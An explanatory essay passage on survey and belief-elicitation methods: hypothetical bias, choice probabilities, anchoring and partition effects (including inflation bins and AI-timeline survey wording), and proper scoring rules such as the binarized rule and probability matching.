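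Purchases can also fall short of stated intentions when nobody exaggerates. Imagine 100 shoppers who each have a 60 percent chance of buying a new product. All 100 honestly say they are more likely to buy it than not, and about 60 do. A researcher who compares the two numbers will report a bias of 40 points. Manski's bound limits how much of such a gap honest uncertainty can explain. If people say yes only when they think they have at least a 50 percent chance of buying, and they are right about themselves on average, the number of buyers should be at least half the number who said yes. Any larger shortfall must have another cause. Uncertainty is also a weak explanation when people answering hypothetically and people spending real money see the same product at the same price and decide on the spot, because both groups then have the same information.

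### Why people overstate

The simplest explanation is that the answer has no financial consequences for the respondent. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* links the gap to what economists call salience, meaning that a person's rewards depend on what she does. Survey respondents may receive a fee, but it is the same whatever they answer. This explains why people might answer carelessly, but not why they tend to overstate what they would pay.

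A wish to look good would explain why people overstate what they would do in hypothetical situations. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* that people typically overstate most for options that seem virtuous. For example, a person can say she would give $50 to protect a wetland and enjoy the credit without giving anything.

People may also forget their budgets. Schmidt and Bijmolt reasoned that this should hardly matter for a chocolate bar, which almost anyone can afford, but should inflate answers about expensive goods. They found a larger bias for products of higher value, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people also buy expensive things less often and so have less practice judging what they would pay. If budgets are the cause, describing the product more fully won't help much, since respondents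 already know how much money they have but don't consider it when they answer.

Finally, some people sincerely try to predict their own behavior and fail. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used hypothetical gambles in their 1979 work on risk because they assumed that people often know how they would behave and have no special reason to hide it. Charles Holt and Susan Laury later compared choices between gambles that paid real money with choices between hypothetical ones. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes their conclusion that people facing hypothetical choices "cannot imagine how they would actually behave" when the stakes are high. If Holt and Laury are right, asking people to be honest will not remove the bias.

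### Asking for percentages

Manski's remedy for incomplete scenarios is to ask for *choice probabilities*, the percent chance that a person would choose each option. He still used hypothetical scenarios himself, and put two of them to Americans aged 50 to 64 in the Survey of Economic Expectations. In the first, respondents imagined turning 66 with the premium for Medicare Part B, the optional insurance for doctors' services, still at about $45 a month. They then gave the percent chance that they would buy the insurance and that they would work full-time. In the second scenario, the premium had doubled to $90.

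A 50-year-old can't know how healthy she will be at 66, or whether her savings will last, and a percentage lets her express this doubt. By comparing answers for the two scenarios, a researcher could estimate the effect of a higher premium without knowing how people decide about work and insurance. Manski calls this prospect "enticing" but warns that it works only if people predict their own behaviour accurately. He also suggests asking people how likely they would be to buy something if a new product came on the market, or to vote for a candidate if some world event happened before the election. He objects to treating a stated choice as the choice the person would really make.

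In 2010, Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Manski applied the method to Israeli consumers' preferences for reliable electricity. They showed that researchers can fit their usual statistical models of choice to such percentages instead of to single choices. Percentages also contain more information. Suppose a consumer gives a 70 percent chance of choosing a cheap but unreliable supply, and 55 percent once the blackouts become longer. The drop shows how much she minds the blackouts. If she had only named her preferred supply, her answer would have been the same both times.

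The answer format can change the results of a hypothetical survey. *Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities* (Herriges, Bhattacharjee and Kling, 2011) used a 2009 survey about lakes in Iowa. The survey varied how much information people received about two imagined lakes, and whether they made a choice or gave probabilities. The two formats implied significantly different preferences. Because the lakes were imaginary, nobody could check which format came closer to real behaviour.

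*Elicited Choice Probability to Account for Uncertain Responses to Hypothetical Travel Survey* (Bigazzi and Hassanpour, 2026), a more recent test, found only small differences. It used answers from 1,169 people in studies of e-bike rebates in British Columbia. One question had four options and asked what they would have bought without the rebate. Another had seven and asked how they would have made recent trips if they had not bought the e-bike. People moved a slider for each option, in steps of 20 percentage points.

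On the purchase question, 59 percent of people were unsure enough to give some chance to more than one option, and 55 percent of the answers about trips did the same. Still, the leading option received an average probability of about 77 percent. Bigazzi and Hassanpour then recalculated the results as if each person had named only the most likely option. The overall share for each option changed by at most 4.4 percentage points.

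The gap is well below the 50 points that Manski's bound allows because errors from people who lean one way partly cancel errors from people who lean the other. Suppose 60 people favour the car and 40 favour the bus, and each gives their favourite a 77 percent chance and the alternative 23 percent. The expected number of car trips is 60 × 0.77 + 40 × 0.23, or about 55, only five fewer than the single choices suggest. The errors cancel less well when one side is much surer than the other. In the Canadian data, few people thought they would have used a different e-bike for a trip, but those who did were fairly certain, so single choices overstated that option.

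Bigazzi and Hassanpour conclude that single choices may be good enough when a survey needs only overall shares, because the sliders take more effort. They had to rescale 45 percent of the purchase answers and 31 percent of the trip answers because those answers did not add up to 100 percent. The test did not include a separate group that made a single choice, so it can't show whether people answer that kind of question differently. Nobody can observe what these buyers would have done without the rebate, so agreement between the formats does not show that either is accurate.

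Asking for a percentage lets people express doubt, but someone who wants to seem generous can exaggerate a percentage as easily as a yes. A simpler method is to ask people who say yes how sure they are, and count only the surest. Penn and Hu (2018) found that such follow-up questions help reduce hypothetical bias. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) reports strong evidence that they can remove the bias completely, or even overcorrect it. For the 100 shoppers with a 60 percent chance of buying, a researcher who counts every yes predicts 100 sales, but if she counts only people who are certain, she overcorrects and predicts none.

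### Using biased answers as predictors

Bernheim and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers are biased and use real choices to learn how to correct them. If the bias is regular, a researcher can measure how hypothetical answers relate to real purchases, then use that relationship to predict purchases in a situation she has not observed.

They tested this in a laboratory with 189 snacks, each at 25 and 75 cents. Some participants made real purchase decisions and others said what they would buy. Averaged over both prices, 31 percent said yes to a snack in the hypothetical version and 24 percent in the real one. Yet the snacks that attracted more hypothetical buyers also tended to attract more real ones, with a correlation of 0.75.

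People exaggerated their response to prices even more. Raising the price to 75 cents reduced real purchases by 7.5 percentage points but hypothetical ones by 15.9, more than twice as much. A researcher who scaled down the hypothetical share of buyers to match the real one would still overestimate the effect of the price.

Rewording the question did not reliably help. Bernheim and colleagues gave some participants a script that urged them to take the imagined choices seriously, and the estimated price effect moved even further from the truth, to 18.8 points. They asked others what people of the same sex would buy, so that participants would not worry about their own image. The estimate fell to 9.1 points, but the answers correlated less closely with real purchases (0.64). The researchers think the improvement was accidental and that people may have answered more randomly.

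To test their method, the researchers imitated the data a shop might have. They kept the real purchases of each snack at only one price, and made the more popular snacks more likely to have the higher price. A simple comparison of expensive and cheap snacks then makes price seem to matter little, because the expensive ones are also the ones people like. To apply the method, the researchers first compared hypothetical and real purchases across the snacks at the prices they had kept. Their results imply that a difference of 10 points in hypothetical purchases went with a difference of about five points in real ones. They then used this relationship to predict real purchases from the hypothetical answers at both prices.

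| How the researchers estimated the effect of the higher price | Fall in the share buying |
|---|---|
| Real purchases at both prices (the true effect) | 7.5 points |
| Real purchases, with one price per snack | 2.5 points |
| Hypothetical answers, taken literally | 15.9 points |
| Hypothetical answers, used as predictors | 7.9 points |

The method can work even when every snack has the same price. With real purchases at 75 cents only, different versions of the method gave estimates of the effect between 7.7 and 9.3 points. With real purchases at 25 cents only, the estimates were much less reliable, ranging from 7.3 to 14.7 points. One reason is that some of the hypothetical measures were high for nearly every snack at 25 cents, so the researchers had few examples of weak demand to help them predict purchases at 75 cents.

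Bernheim and colleagues also tried the method outside the laboratory, on a website where people lend money to small borrowers. For some loans, a third party matches what the lenders put in. Online workers looked at borrowers' profiles with and without a match and gave their hypothetical reactions. A field experiment on the website then assigned matches at random, and the predicted effect was close to the measured one. The method also suggested that matching would help the unmatched loans about twice as much as it helped loans that already had a match. The experiment could not test this because it could not measure the effect on loans that would have had a match anyway.

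The correction depends on the relationship between hypothetical and real choices staying the same in the new situation. Bernheim and colleagues do not claim that it always does. They expect the method to work best when researchers can describe the situation fully and the respondents resemble the people who will make the real decisions. The method also requires data on real choices in a comparable situation, which are unavailable for a survey about something entirely new.

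## How wording and answer scales change stated probabilities

Questions about real events require less imagination, but the answers can still depend on how the researcher asks. In the surveys below, people estimated the chance of a recession, falling prices, or machines outperforming humans, and their estimates changed when researchers asked about the same event in a different way. None of the researchers paid for accuracy, so these surveys cannot show whether payment would have reduced the effect.

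### A number in the question

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

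Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, applied the same two steps to a forecast. In early July 2024 they asked 1,012 people in Israel about the chance of a recession between July and September. Some first said whether it was higher or lower than 5 percent, and others whether it was higher or lower than 40 percent. Everyone then gave an estimate on a slider from 0 to 100. The two groups' average estimates differed by only 3.5 percentage points, a tenth of the 35-point gap between the anchors.

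The researchers had based these numbers on an American study, and both were below what the average Israeli respondent believed in a gloomy summer. Later that month they asked a new sample about 10 or 80 percent, and the difference rose to 16 points. They then gave 1,030 more people one of 51 anchors between 0 and 100. The average forecast was about 43 percent for every anchor from 0 to 40. It rose mainly as the anchor went from 40 to 55 and again from 80 to 90, and reached about 63 percent. The original anchors were both on the flat part of this curve. Finding little difference between two anchors therefore doesn't show that numbers in the question have no effect on the answers.

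Anchors can have a much larger effect when the scale has no upper end. The same researchers asked whether the average Israeli household gave more or less than a certain amount to charity each year, either 120 or 12,000 shekels. The typical estimate was about five and a half times as high after the larger number.

One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the number in the question and adjust too little. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues favour the view that someone asked whether the chance is above 80 percent looks for reasons why it might be, and still has those reasons in mind when she gives her own figure. If so, the anchor changes what she believes. Under a rival theory, it changes only how she uses the scale, so she expresses the same belief as a different number. The distinction matters for payment because rewarding honesty may correct a misreport, but if the question has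 already changed her belief, she will honestly report the changed belief.

The evidence suggests that the anchors changed people's beliefs, but it is not conclusive. When 895 of the respondents answered again about nine days later, with no anchor, the two groups still differed by 4.7 points. A passing change in how people use a slider should not last that long, though some may have remembered their first answer. Each point that the anchor added to the stated chance of a recession also added about half a point to the stated chance that national unemployment would rise. However, a question about national unemployment with verbal answers, from "strongly increase" to "strongly decrease", showed no such effect, which would be expected if the anchor had partly changed how people used percentages.

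Some respondents may also have taken 80 percent as a hint about what experts thought, which they could not have done with a number from a wheel of fortune. If so, they were responding to what looked like information, and part of the effect is not strictly a framing effect.

### Thresholds from the respondent

Survey questions often have to include numbers that could anchor the answers. To learn how uncertain someone is about her income, for example, a researcher may ask for the chance that it will be below $30,000, then below $40,000, and so on. Manski's solution is to let respondents determine these thresholds. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, he and Dominitz first asked people for the lowest and highest household income they thought possible over the next year, then used the two answers to choose the thresholds for the questions that followed. A person who named $20,000 and $60,000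 would hear numbers within that range. The opening questions were also meant to get people thinking about the extremes, which makes them less likely to focus too narrowly on the outcome they consider most likely.

The questions still contain numbers, but these now come from the respondent's beliefs instead of the researcher's. Because different people answer about different thresholds, the researcher has to estimate each person's full distribution before comparing respondents.

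### How many categories the question lists

A list of possible answers can influence people even if no single number on it does. *Partition dependence* is the tendency of an event's stated probability to change with the number of categories the question lists. In a simple model of it, people start from an even split over the categories and move only part of the way towards what they believe:

*p* = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*q*

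Here *p* is the probability the person states, *q* is her own belief, and *n* is the number of categories. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how much she relies on the even split.

Suppose her *w* is 0.3 and she believes inflation has a 20 percent chance of exceeding 4 percent next year. One survey offers two categories, "above 4 percent" and "4 percent or less". Another keeps the first category but divides the second into three, making four in all.

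- Two categories: 0.3/2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, or 29 percent
- Four categories: 0.3/4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.215, or 21.5 percent

Her stated chance of high inflation falls by 7.5 points because the researcher described low inflation in more detail.

The four-category answer is closer to her belief, but adding categories does not always reduce the error. Subtracting *q* from both sides of the formula gives the error, *w*(1/*n* − *q*). With five categories, the even split is 20 percent, which equals her belief, so she reports it exactly. With ten, she says 17 percent, which is below her belief instead of above it. No number of categories removes the error for everyone, because people hold different beliefs.

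The Left/Right game has two categories, so the model predicts answers too close to 50. An observer with the same *w* who believed Left had an 80 percent chance would say 71. Palfrey and Wang's observers made the opposite mistake at the top of the scale, where their forecasts of Green were far too high under one payment rule. Their overconfidence outweighed any tendency to lean towards an even split.

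### Answer bins in inflation surveys

Central banks ask households how likely inflation is to be in each of several ranges, or *bins*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York developed the best-known version, and several other major central banks have adopted the format. Its ten bins are symmetric around zero, so half of them describe *deflation*, a fall in the general level of prices. An even split over these bins would give deflation a 50 percent chance. When an event covers *k* of the *n* categories, the first term of the formula becomes *wk*/*n*.

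Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, a discussion paper of Germany's Bundesbank, compared the New York bins with a method that lists no bins and never requires respondents to state a probability. Each respondent first names the lowest and highest inflation she thinks possible, much as in Manski's income questions. If she says 0 and 20 percent, she then chooses whether inflation is more likely to be below or above 10. If she chooses above, the next question uses 15, and the range keeps narrowing until it reaches roughly the level that she thinks inflation is as likely to exceed as to fall below. Further questions divide each half in the same way.

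In November 2024, when American inflation was 2.6 percent, the researchers randomly assigned 4,018 Americans to one of the two methods. People who filled in the bins gave deflation a 17 percent chance on average, compared with 4 percent among those who set their own range.

The second group's answers suggest that the bins produced much of this difference. Only 11.4 percent of that group gave a negative number when asked for the lowest possible rate. Even if all of them had been certain of deflation, the group's average probability of deflation could not have exceeded 11.4 percent, yet the average from the bins was 17 percent. If the true average belief was 4 percent, the partition model reproduces the result with a *w* of 0.29, because 0.29 × 50 + 0.71 × 4 is about 17. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues did not test this model. They cite another concern, that respondents may infer that the designers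 expect inflation near zero because the bins there are narrower than the outer ones.

A British survey of 811 people in September 2023, when inflation was 6.3 percent, helps to separate the effect of where the bins are placed from the effect of using bins at all. Some respondents saw the New York bins, and others saw bins of the same widths centred on a forecast they had just given.

| How British respondents answered | Average chance given to deflation | Average inflation implied by the answers |
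|---|---|---|
| New York bins, centred on zero | 13.3% | 5.1% |
| Same bins, centred on the respondent's own forecast | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Range set by the respondent | 1.4% to 2.8%, depending on the version | 6.2% |

Moving the bins removed about half of the deflation answers and brought average inflation into line with the other method. It does not settle how wide the bins should be. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues cite work by Becker and colleagues in which stretching or compressing the scale also changed the answers. A central bank that adjusts its bins as inflation changes will also find it harder to compare answers across years.

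To test which method came closer to what people believe, the researchers calculated the chance of deflation implied by each American respondent's answers and asked her whether it looked about right, without telling her where the figure came from. Of those who had used the bins, 46 percent agreed and 42 percent said it should be lower. Of those who had set their own range, 56 percent agreed, and the rest more often wanted a higher figure than a lower one. The bins seem to overstate the chance people give to deflation more than the self-set ranges understate it.

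An experiment in which the true probabilities were known gave a similar result. Participants drew 20 numbers, some of them negative, from a set of 100, and then described what they expected from another draw. With the bins, they typically overstated the chance of a negative number by 11 percentage points. With their own range, they understated it by 3 points when the set was symmetric and by 10 when it was skewed, because they were reluctant to name a negative number as the lowest possible. Questions that take their numbers from the respondent therefore have their own bias, which in the skewed case was almost as large as the bias they were meant to correct.

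### Asking for a year or for a chance

There are two ways to ask people to forecast when something will happen. In a *fixed-probability question*, they give the year by which the event has, say, a 50 percent chance of happening. In a *fixed-year question*, they give the chance that it will happen by a given year. Both answers describe the same rising curve of probability over time, so someone who says there is a 50 percent chance by 2045 should also say 50 percent when asked about 2045.

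Surveys of AI researchers have compared the two forms since 2016. The first was published as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Grace and colleagues regarded the two forms as logically equivalent, but the choice of form affected the answers to every forecasting question. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. After adjustment for respondents' backgrounds, the fixed-probability form brought the date about 29 percent closer.

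The gap was larger in the 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each of the 2,778 participants saw either only fixed-year questions or only fixed-probability questions. On the same question about all tasks, the fixed-year answers implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, and the fixed-probability answers implied the same chance within 17. Fixed-year questions had also produced later dates in 2022.

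The researchers got these figures by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves, so the fitting might have created the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before this processing.

| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-year question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the chance reach 10%? | In 5 years | What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% |
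| When will it reach 50%? | In 20 years | What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| When will it reach 90%? | In 50 years | What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |

The gap already appears in the raw answers. For the same 20 years, the first form yields 50 percent and the second 30. The gap is just as clear for a single occupation. When asked about 2043, the median researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's work by then. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, only about 15 percent chose 2043 or later.

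The survey's published forecasts combine answers from both forms. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined date for all tasks moved 13 years closer, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two wordings in 2023. The change is still informative because both rounds used both forms, but the date itself is less informative because it depends on how many people answered each form.

Nobody has established why the forms differ. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the same effect in a 2019 survey but leaves open both the cause and which form is more accurate. A tendency to split probability evenly between the possible outcomes is not enough to explain the pattern. A fixed-year question has two possible outcomes, so this tendency would raise small chances towards 50 percent. But the fixed-year group gave only a 10 percent chance for the first ten years, while the other group expected the chance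 to reach 10 percent in five. Anchoring is a possible explanation, because a question that mentions 10, 20 and 40 years may lead people to think in decades. Checking forecasts that have since come due would not easily show which form is better, because if progress has been faster than nearly everyone expected, the form that produces earlier dates will look more accurate whatever its merits.

Another change in wording had a far larger effect in the same survey. Some participants forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50 percent date was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks. Grace and colleagues say this would be a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event, but they are not sure that respondents saw it that way. In addition, only participants asked about tasks were told to assume that science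 would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations were first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The 69-year difference is therefore weaker evidence of a framing effect than the 17-year one.

The gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions does not appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first be able to perceive and feel from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50 percent. Those years did not differ significantly between the two question forms (*p* = 0.88).

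That test compared only the middle of the curves, and the raw answers disagree at the ends. AI researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 90 percent gave a median of 2100, but those asked for the chance by 2100 gave a median of 70 percent. The gap was wider among the public, where the first group put a 90 percent chance at 2075 and the second gave 60 percent for 2100. For early dates the order was reversed. Researchers asked for the chance by 2034 said 25 percent, while the median answers of those asked for years were 2030 for a 10 percent chance and 2050 for 50 percent, which imply about 18 percent by 2034 if the chance rises steadily between those dates. Fixed-year answers were therefore higher for early dates and lower for late ones, as a pull towards an even split would predict, and the curves crossed near the point that the test compared.

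Respondents to this survey's fixed-probability form could not answer "never", another flaw that Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes this thinks the chance that they will have it by any given year is at most 75 percent, so she cannot honestly say when it will reach 90 percent. Any year she enters will make her look more confident than she is. A fixed-year question avoids this because she can give 75 percent or less for any year.

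### Percentages and "1 in X"

A percentage scale that allows only whole numbers has no values between 0 and 1%. A person who thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000 has to report either no risk or one a hundred times too large. Researchers can instead allow decimals or ask for the answer as "1 in X", with no upper limit on X.

The answer scale may greatly change the probabilities people state. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online post, the institute asked people in 2023 for the chance that humans would go extinct by 2100. The median was 5 percent (1 in 20) when they answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when they answered as "1 in X".

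A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about the institute's research, attributes the drop to asking for odds instead of percentages. But the "1 in X" version also gave examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Those examples may have taught people what very small probabilities look like, or they may have acted as anchors. X has no upper limit, and the charity question shows how far an anchor can move answers on such a scale.

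Comparing percentages given without examples to "1 in X" answers given with them cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, and neither median is a reliable measure of what the public believed. A direct test of the format would need four groups, with each format shown both with and without the examples. If the examples caused the drop, adding them to the percentage question should lower those answers too, provided people can enter decimals. If the format caused it, people should give tiny chances in the "1 in X" form even without reading about lightning.

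## How payment rules reward an honest probability

Paying for a forecast gives the person answering a reason to work out which number will earn the most. Suppose an observer of the Left/Right game thinks the player has a 70 percent chance of pressing Left in round six. The researcher doesn't know what she believes, but has to choose a payment rule that makes 70 percent her best answer.

### The quadratic rule

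The quadratic rule, a rescaled version of Brier's score, pays

*S* = 1 − (*x* − *r*)²

Here *r* is the reported probability of Left, written as a fraction, and *x* is 1 if the player presses Left and 0 if the player presses Right. Suppose the highest possible payment is $1, and an observer thinks Left has a 70 percent chance. If she reports 70 percent, she earns 1 − 0.3², or 91 cents, if the player presses Left, and 1 − 0.7², or 51 cents, if the player presses Right. She therefore expects 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51, or 79 cents. If she reported 50 percent, she would earn 75 cents either way. If she reported 100 percent, she would earn either $1 or nothing, for an average of 70 cents.

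The same calculation works for any belief *p*. The expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

The report appears only in the last term, so an observer who misreports expects to lose the square of the difference between her report and her belief. She avoids this loss only by reporting exactly what she believes.

Because the payment rule uses squares, each point an observer adds to her report earns her less than the previous one if the player presses Left and costs her more if the player presses Right. If she believes the probability of Left is 70 percent, she gains on average by raising her report one point from 60 percent, since the extra point earns her about 0.8 cents if the player presses Left and costs her about 1.2 cents if the player presses Right. At 70 percent, the extra point earns 0.6 cents or costs 1.4, and her expected gain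 equals her expected loss. Beyond 70, each further point loses money on average.

### Linear and logarithmic rules

The earlier rule of one cent per percentage point is linear, 1 − |*x* − *r*|, and has no such balance. Each extra point on Left earns or costs the observer one cent whatever her current forecast, so if she believes Left has a 70 percent chance, she should report 100 percent.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened. The rule is proper. Its best possible score is zero, and all other scores are negative. The table shows the average score an observer with a 70 percent belief can expect under each rule.

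| Report | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | −0.63 |
| 70% | **0.79** | 0.58 | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | **0.70** | minus infinity |

Schlag and colleagues show that the logarithmic rule is the only smooth proper rule whose score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred and uses the same formula for every outcome. But an observer who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs owes an infinite amount. Researchers who use the rule have to cap the loss, and the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

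The quadratic rule has the opposite weakness, because it hardly penalises mistakes about rare events. Someone who believes a risk is 1 in 10,000 but reports 1 percent expects to lose about 0.01 percent of the top payment, or a tenth of a cent if the top payment is $10. This rule would give people almost no reason to distinguish the tiny probabilities that a scale of whole percentages cannot express.

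### Risk aversion

All these calculations assume the observer cares only about her average payment. Most people in laboratory experiments are *risk-averse*, meaning they would accept somewhat less on average to avoid a gamble.

Healy uses a menu of three options to explain the problem: $100 if the event happens, $100 if it doesn't, or $75 for certain. Someone who cares only about her average payoff bets on the event if she thinks its chance is above 75 percent. If the value she places on money instead rises with its square root, $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. She then values $100 at 10 and $75 at about 8.7, so she bets on the event only if she thinks its chance is above 87 percent. A researcher who sees her take the $75 cannot tell whether she doubts the event will happen or dislikes risk.

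A scoring rule is a longer menu of the same kind, in which every possible report selects one pair of payments. Under the quadratic rule, the observer with a belief of 70 percent and square-root utility chooses *r* to maximise

0.7 √(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.3 √(1 − *r*²)

Her best report is about 65 percent. Saying 65 instead of 70 lowers her average payment by only a quarter of a cent and shrinks the gap between her two possible payments from 40 cents to 30. If she believed 90 percent, she would say about 83. If she believed 50 percent, she would report her true belief, since that report carries no risk.

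Under the quadratic rule, risk aversion pulls reports towards 50 percent. Partition dependence does the same when a question has two categories, so a researcher who sees answers near 50 percent cannot tell which of the two is responsible.

Frank Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small. This doesn't help someone with square-root utility, because cutting all payments to a tenth reduces the value of every option by the same factor, so 65 percent remains the best report. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof by Armantier and Treich that smaller stakes reduce the distortion only for people whose risk aversion, measured relative to the amount at stake, grows with that amount. For people whose relative risk aversion shrinks as the amount grows, smaller stakes make the distortion worse. Armantier and Treich's participants distorted their reports less when the payments were low, but low payments also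 give people less reason to think about their answers.

A researcher who knew the observer's attitude to risk could correct for it. If she had square-root utility, for example, he could pay her the square of the quadratic score, and she would again do best by reporting her true belief. Researchers rarely know a person's attitude to risk, so Offerman and colleagues proposed estimating the distortion from events with known chances, such as rolls of two ten-sided dice. If a participant says 65 percent when the true chance is 70 percent, the researcher can read her later answers of 65 percent as 70 percent. However, they found that many people said 50 percent for a range of chances near the middle of the scale, and no correction can recover the belief behind such an answer.

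Schlag and van der Weele have shown that if the researcher doesn't know the observer's attitude to risk, no rule that pays a fixed amount of money for each combination of report and outcome can guarantee an honest report. The two most common solutions therefore reward the observer with chances of winning a prize.

### The binarized scoring rule

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010) turns the quadratic score into a lottery with one prize, say $10. The procedure has four steps for the Left/Right game.

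1. The observer reports a probability, *r*.
2. The player presses a button, and the researcher calculates the squared error, (*x* − *r*)².
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The observer wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the number drawn, and otherwise gets nothing.

If an observer reports a 70 percent chance of Left and the player presses Left, her squared error is 0.09, so she has a 91 percent chance of winning $10. If the player presses Right, her squared error is 0.49 and her chance of winning is 51 percent. These are the same figures as before, when they were amounts in cents. If she believes the chance of Left is 70 percent, she puts her overall chance of winning at 79 percent.

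Her attitude to risk no longer affects her best report because only two results are possible. If *u* is the value she places on money and *w* is her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

*u*($0) + *w*[*u*($10) − *u*($0)]

The term in square brackets is positive for anyone who prefers $10 to nothing. Whatever the term's size, she does best by making *w* as large as possible, and the earlier derivation shows that she does this by reporting her belief.

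The proof also requires that the observer have no stake in the event, since otherwise she could use the forecast as insurance. Her beliefs must behave like probabilities, and she must combine them correctly with the chances in the lottery, averaging 91 and 51 percent with weights of 70 and 30. Healy describes the experimental evidence on whether people combine chances this way as mostly negative, although experiments with scoring rules have been an exception. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) reports one such experiment, in which participants' forecasts were closer to known probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic one.

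The squared error is also hard to explain to people who dislike formulas. Wilson and Vespa, in *Paired-Uniform Scoring* (2016), describe an equivalent procedure that doesn't need a formula. The computer draws two numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the observer wins if her report is larger than at least one of them. If it doesn't happen, she wins if her report is smaller than at least one of them.

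Suppose she reports 70. If the event happens, she loses only if both numbers are above 70, a chance of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If it doesn't happen, she loses only if both are below 70, a chance of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. Her chances of winning are again 91 and 51 percent. Wilson and Vespa also describe a version for interviews outside the laboratory, in which the respondent picks one of eleven ranges of probability and the interviewer rolls two ten-sided dice.

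### Probability matching

*Probability matching* replaces the score with a choice between a bet on Left and a lottery ticket for the same prize. The observer states the chance of winning the lottery that would make her value the two equally. If she believes there is a 70 percent chance that the player will press Left, she values a bet that pays $10 if the player does so the same as a lottery ticket with a 70 percent chance of $10.

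After she reports *r*, the computer draws a number *q* between 0 and 100 percent. If *q* is higher than *r*, she gets a lottery ticket that wins the $10 with chance *q*. Otherwise she gets the bet on Left. The draw sets the ticket's chance of winning, and her report only determines whether she gets the ticket or the bet.

Misreporting can lower her chance of winning, by her own estimate, but cannot raise it. Suppose she believes 70 but says 60. If the draw is below 60, she gets the bet either way, and if it is above 70, she gets the ticket either way. But if the draw is 65, she gets a ticket with a 65 percent chance of winning instead of a bet that she thinks has a 70 percent chance. If she says 80 and the draw is 75, she gets the bet instead of a ticket with a 75 percent chance.

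Researchers can present the same choice as a list. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy 2020) recommends this format as simpler than the usual descriptions in terms of auctions or random numbers. Each of 100 rows offers the bet on Left or a lottery ticket whose chance of winning rises from 1 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. The observer chooses in every row, and the researcher then picks one row at random and gives the observer what she chose in it. The row at which she switches from the bet to the ticket reveals her belief. Some people switch back and forth, so the researcher cannot record a single belief for them.

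The list requires less of the observer than the binarized rule does. She only has to choose the option she prefers in each row, without averaging chances across the lottery and the event. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* states Karni's version and likewise assumes little more than that her probabilities are coherent and that she prefers a higher chance of the larger sum.

This result depends on paying in chances. In an older method, the researcher asks what sum of money the observer would value as much as the bet. If the bet pays $100 when an event happens, an observer with square-root utility who thinks the event is 70 percent likely would value the bet at only $49. A researcher who ignored her attitude to risk would conclude that she thought the event was 49 percent likely.

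The method has no consistent name because it has been invented or adapted so often, according to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*. Many economists call it BDM, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who used a similar random draw in 1964 to find out how much people value goods.

### One cent in the dollar

Both repairs make an honest report the best choice, but only slightly better than one that is a little off. Under the binarized rule, reporting *r* instead of the honest probability *p* lowers the chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)². A misreport of ten percentage points therefore lowers the expected payment by 0.1², or 1 percent of the prize.

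Under probability matching the cost is half as large. An observer who says 60 instead of 70 suffers only if the draw falls between those numbers, which happens 10 percent of the time. When it does, her ticket has a 65 percent chance on average and the bet she gave up had a 70 percent chance, so she loses five percentage points. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent of the prize. In general, her overall chance of winning is

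*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)/2 = (1 + *p*²)/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2

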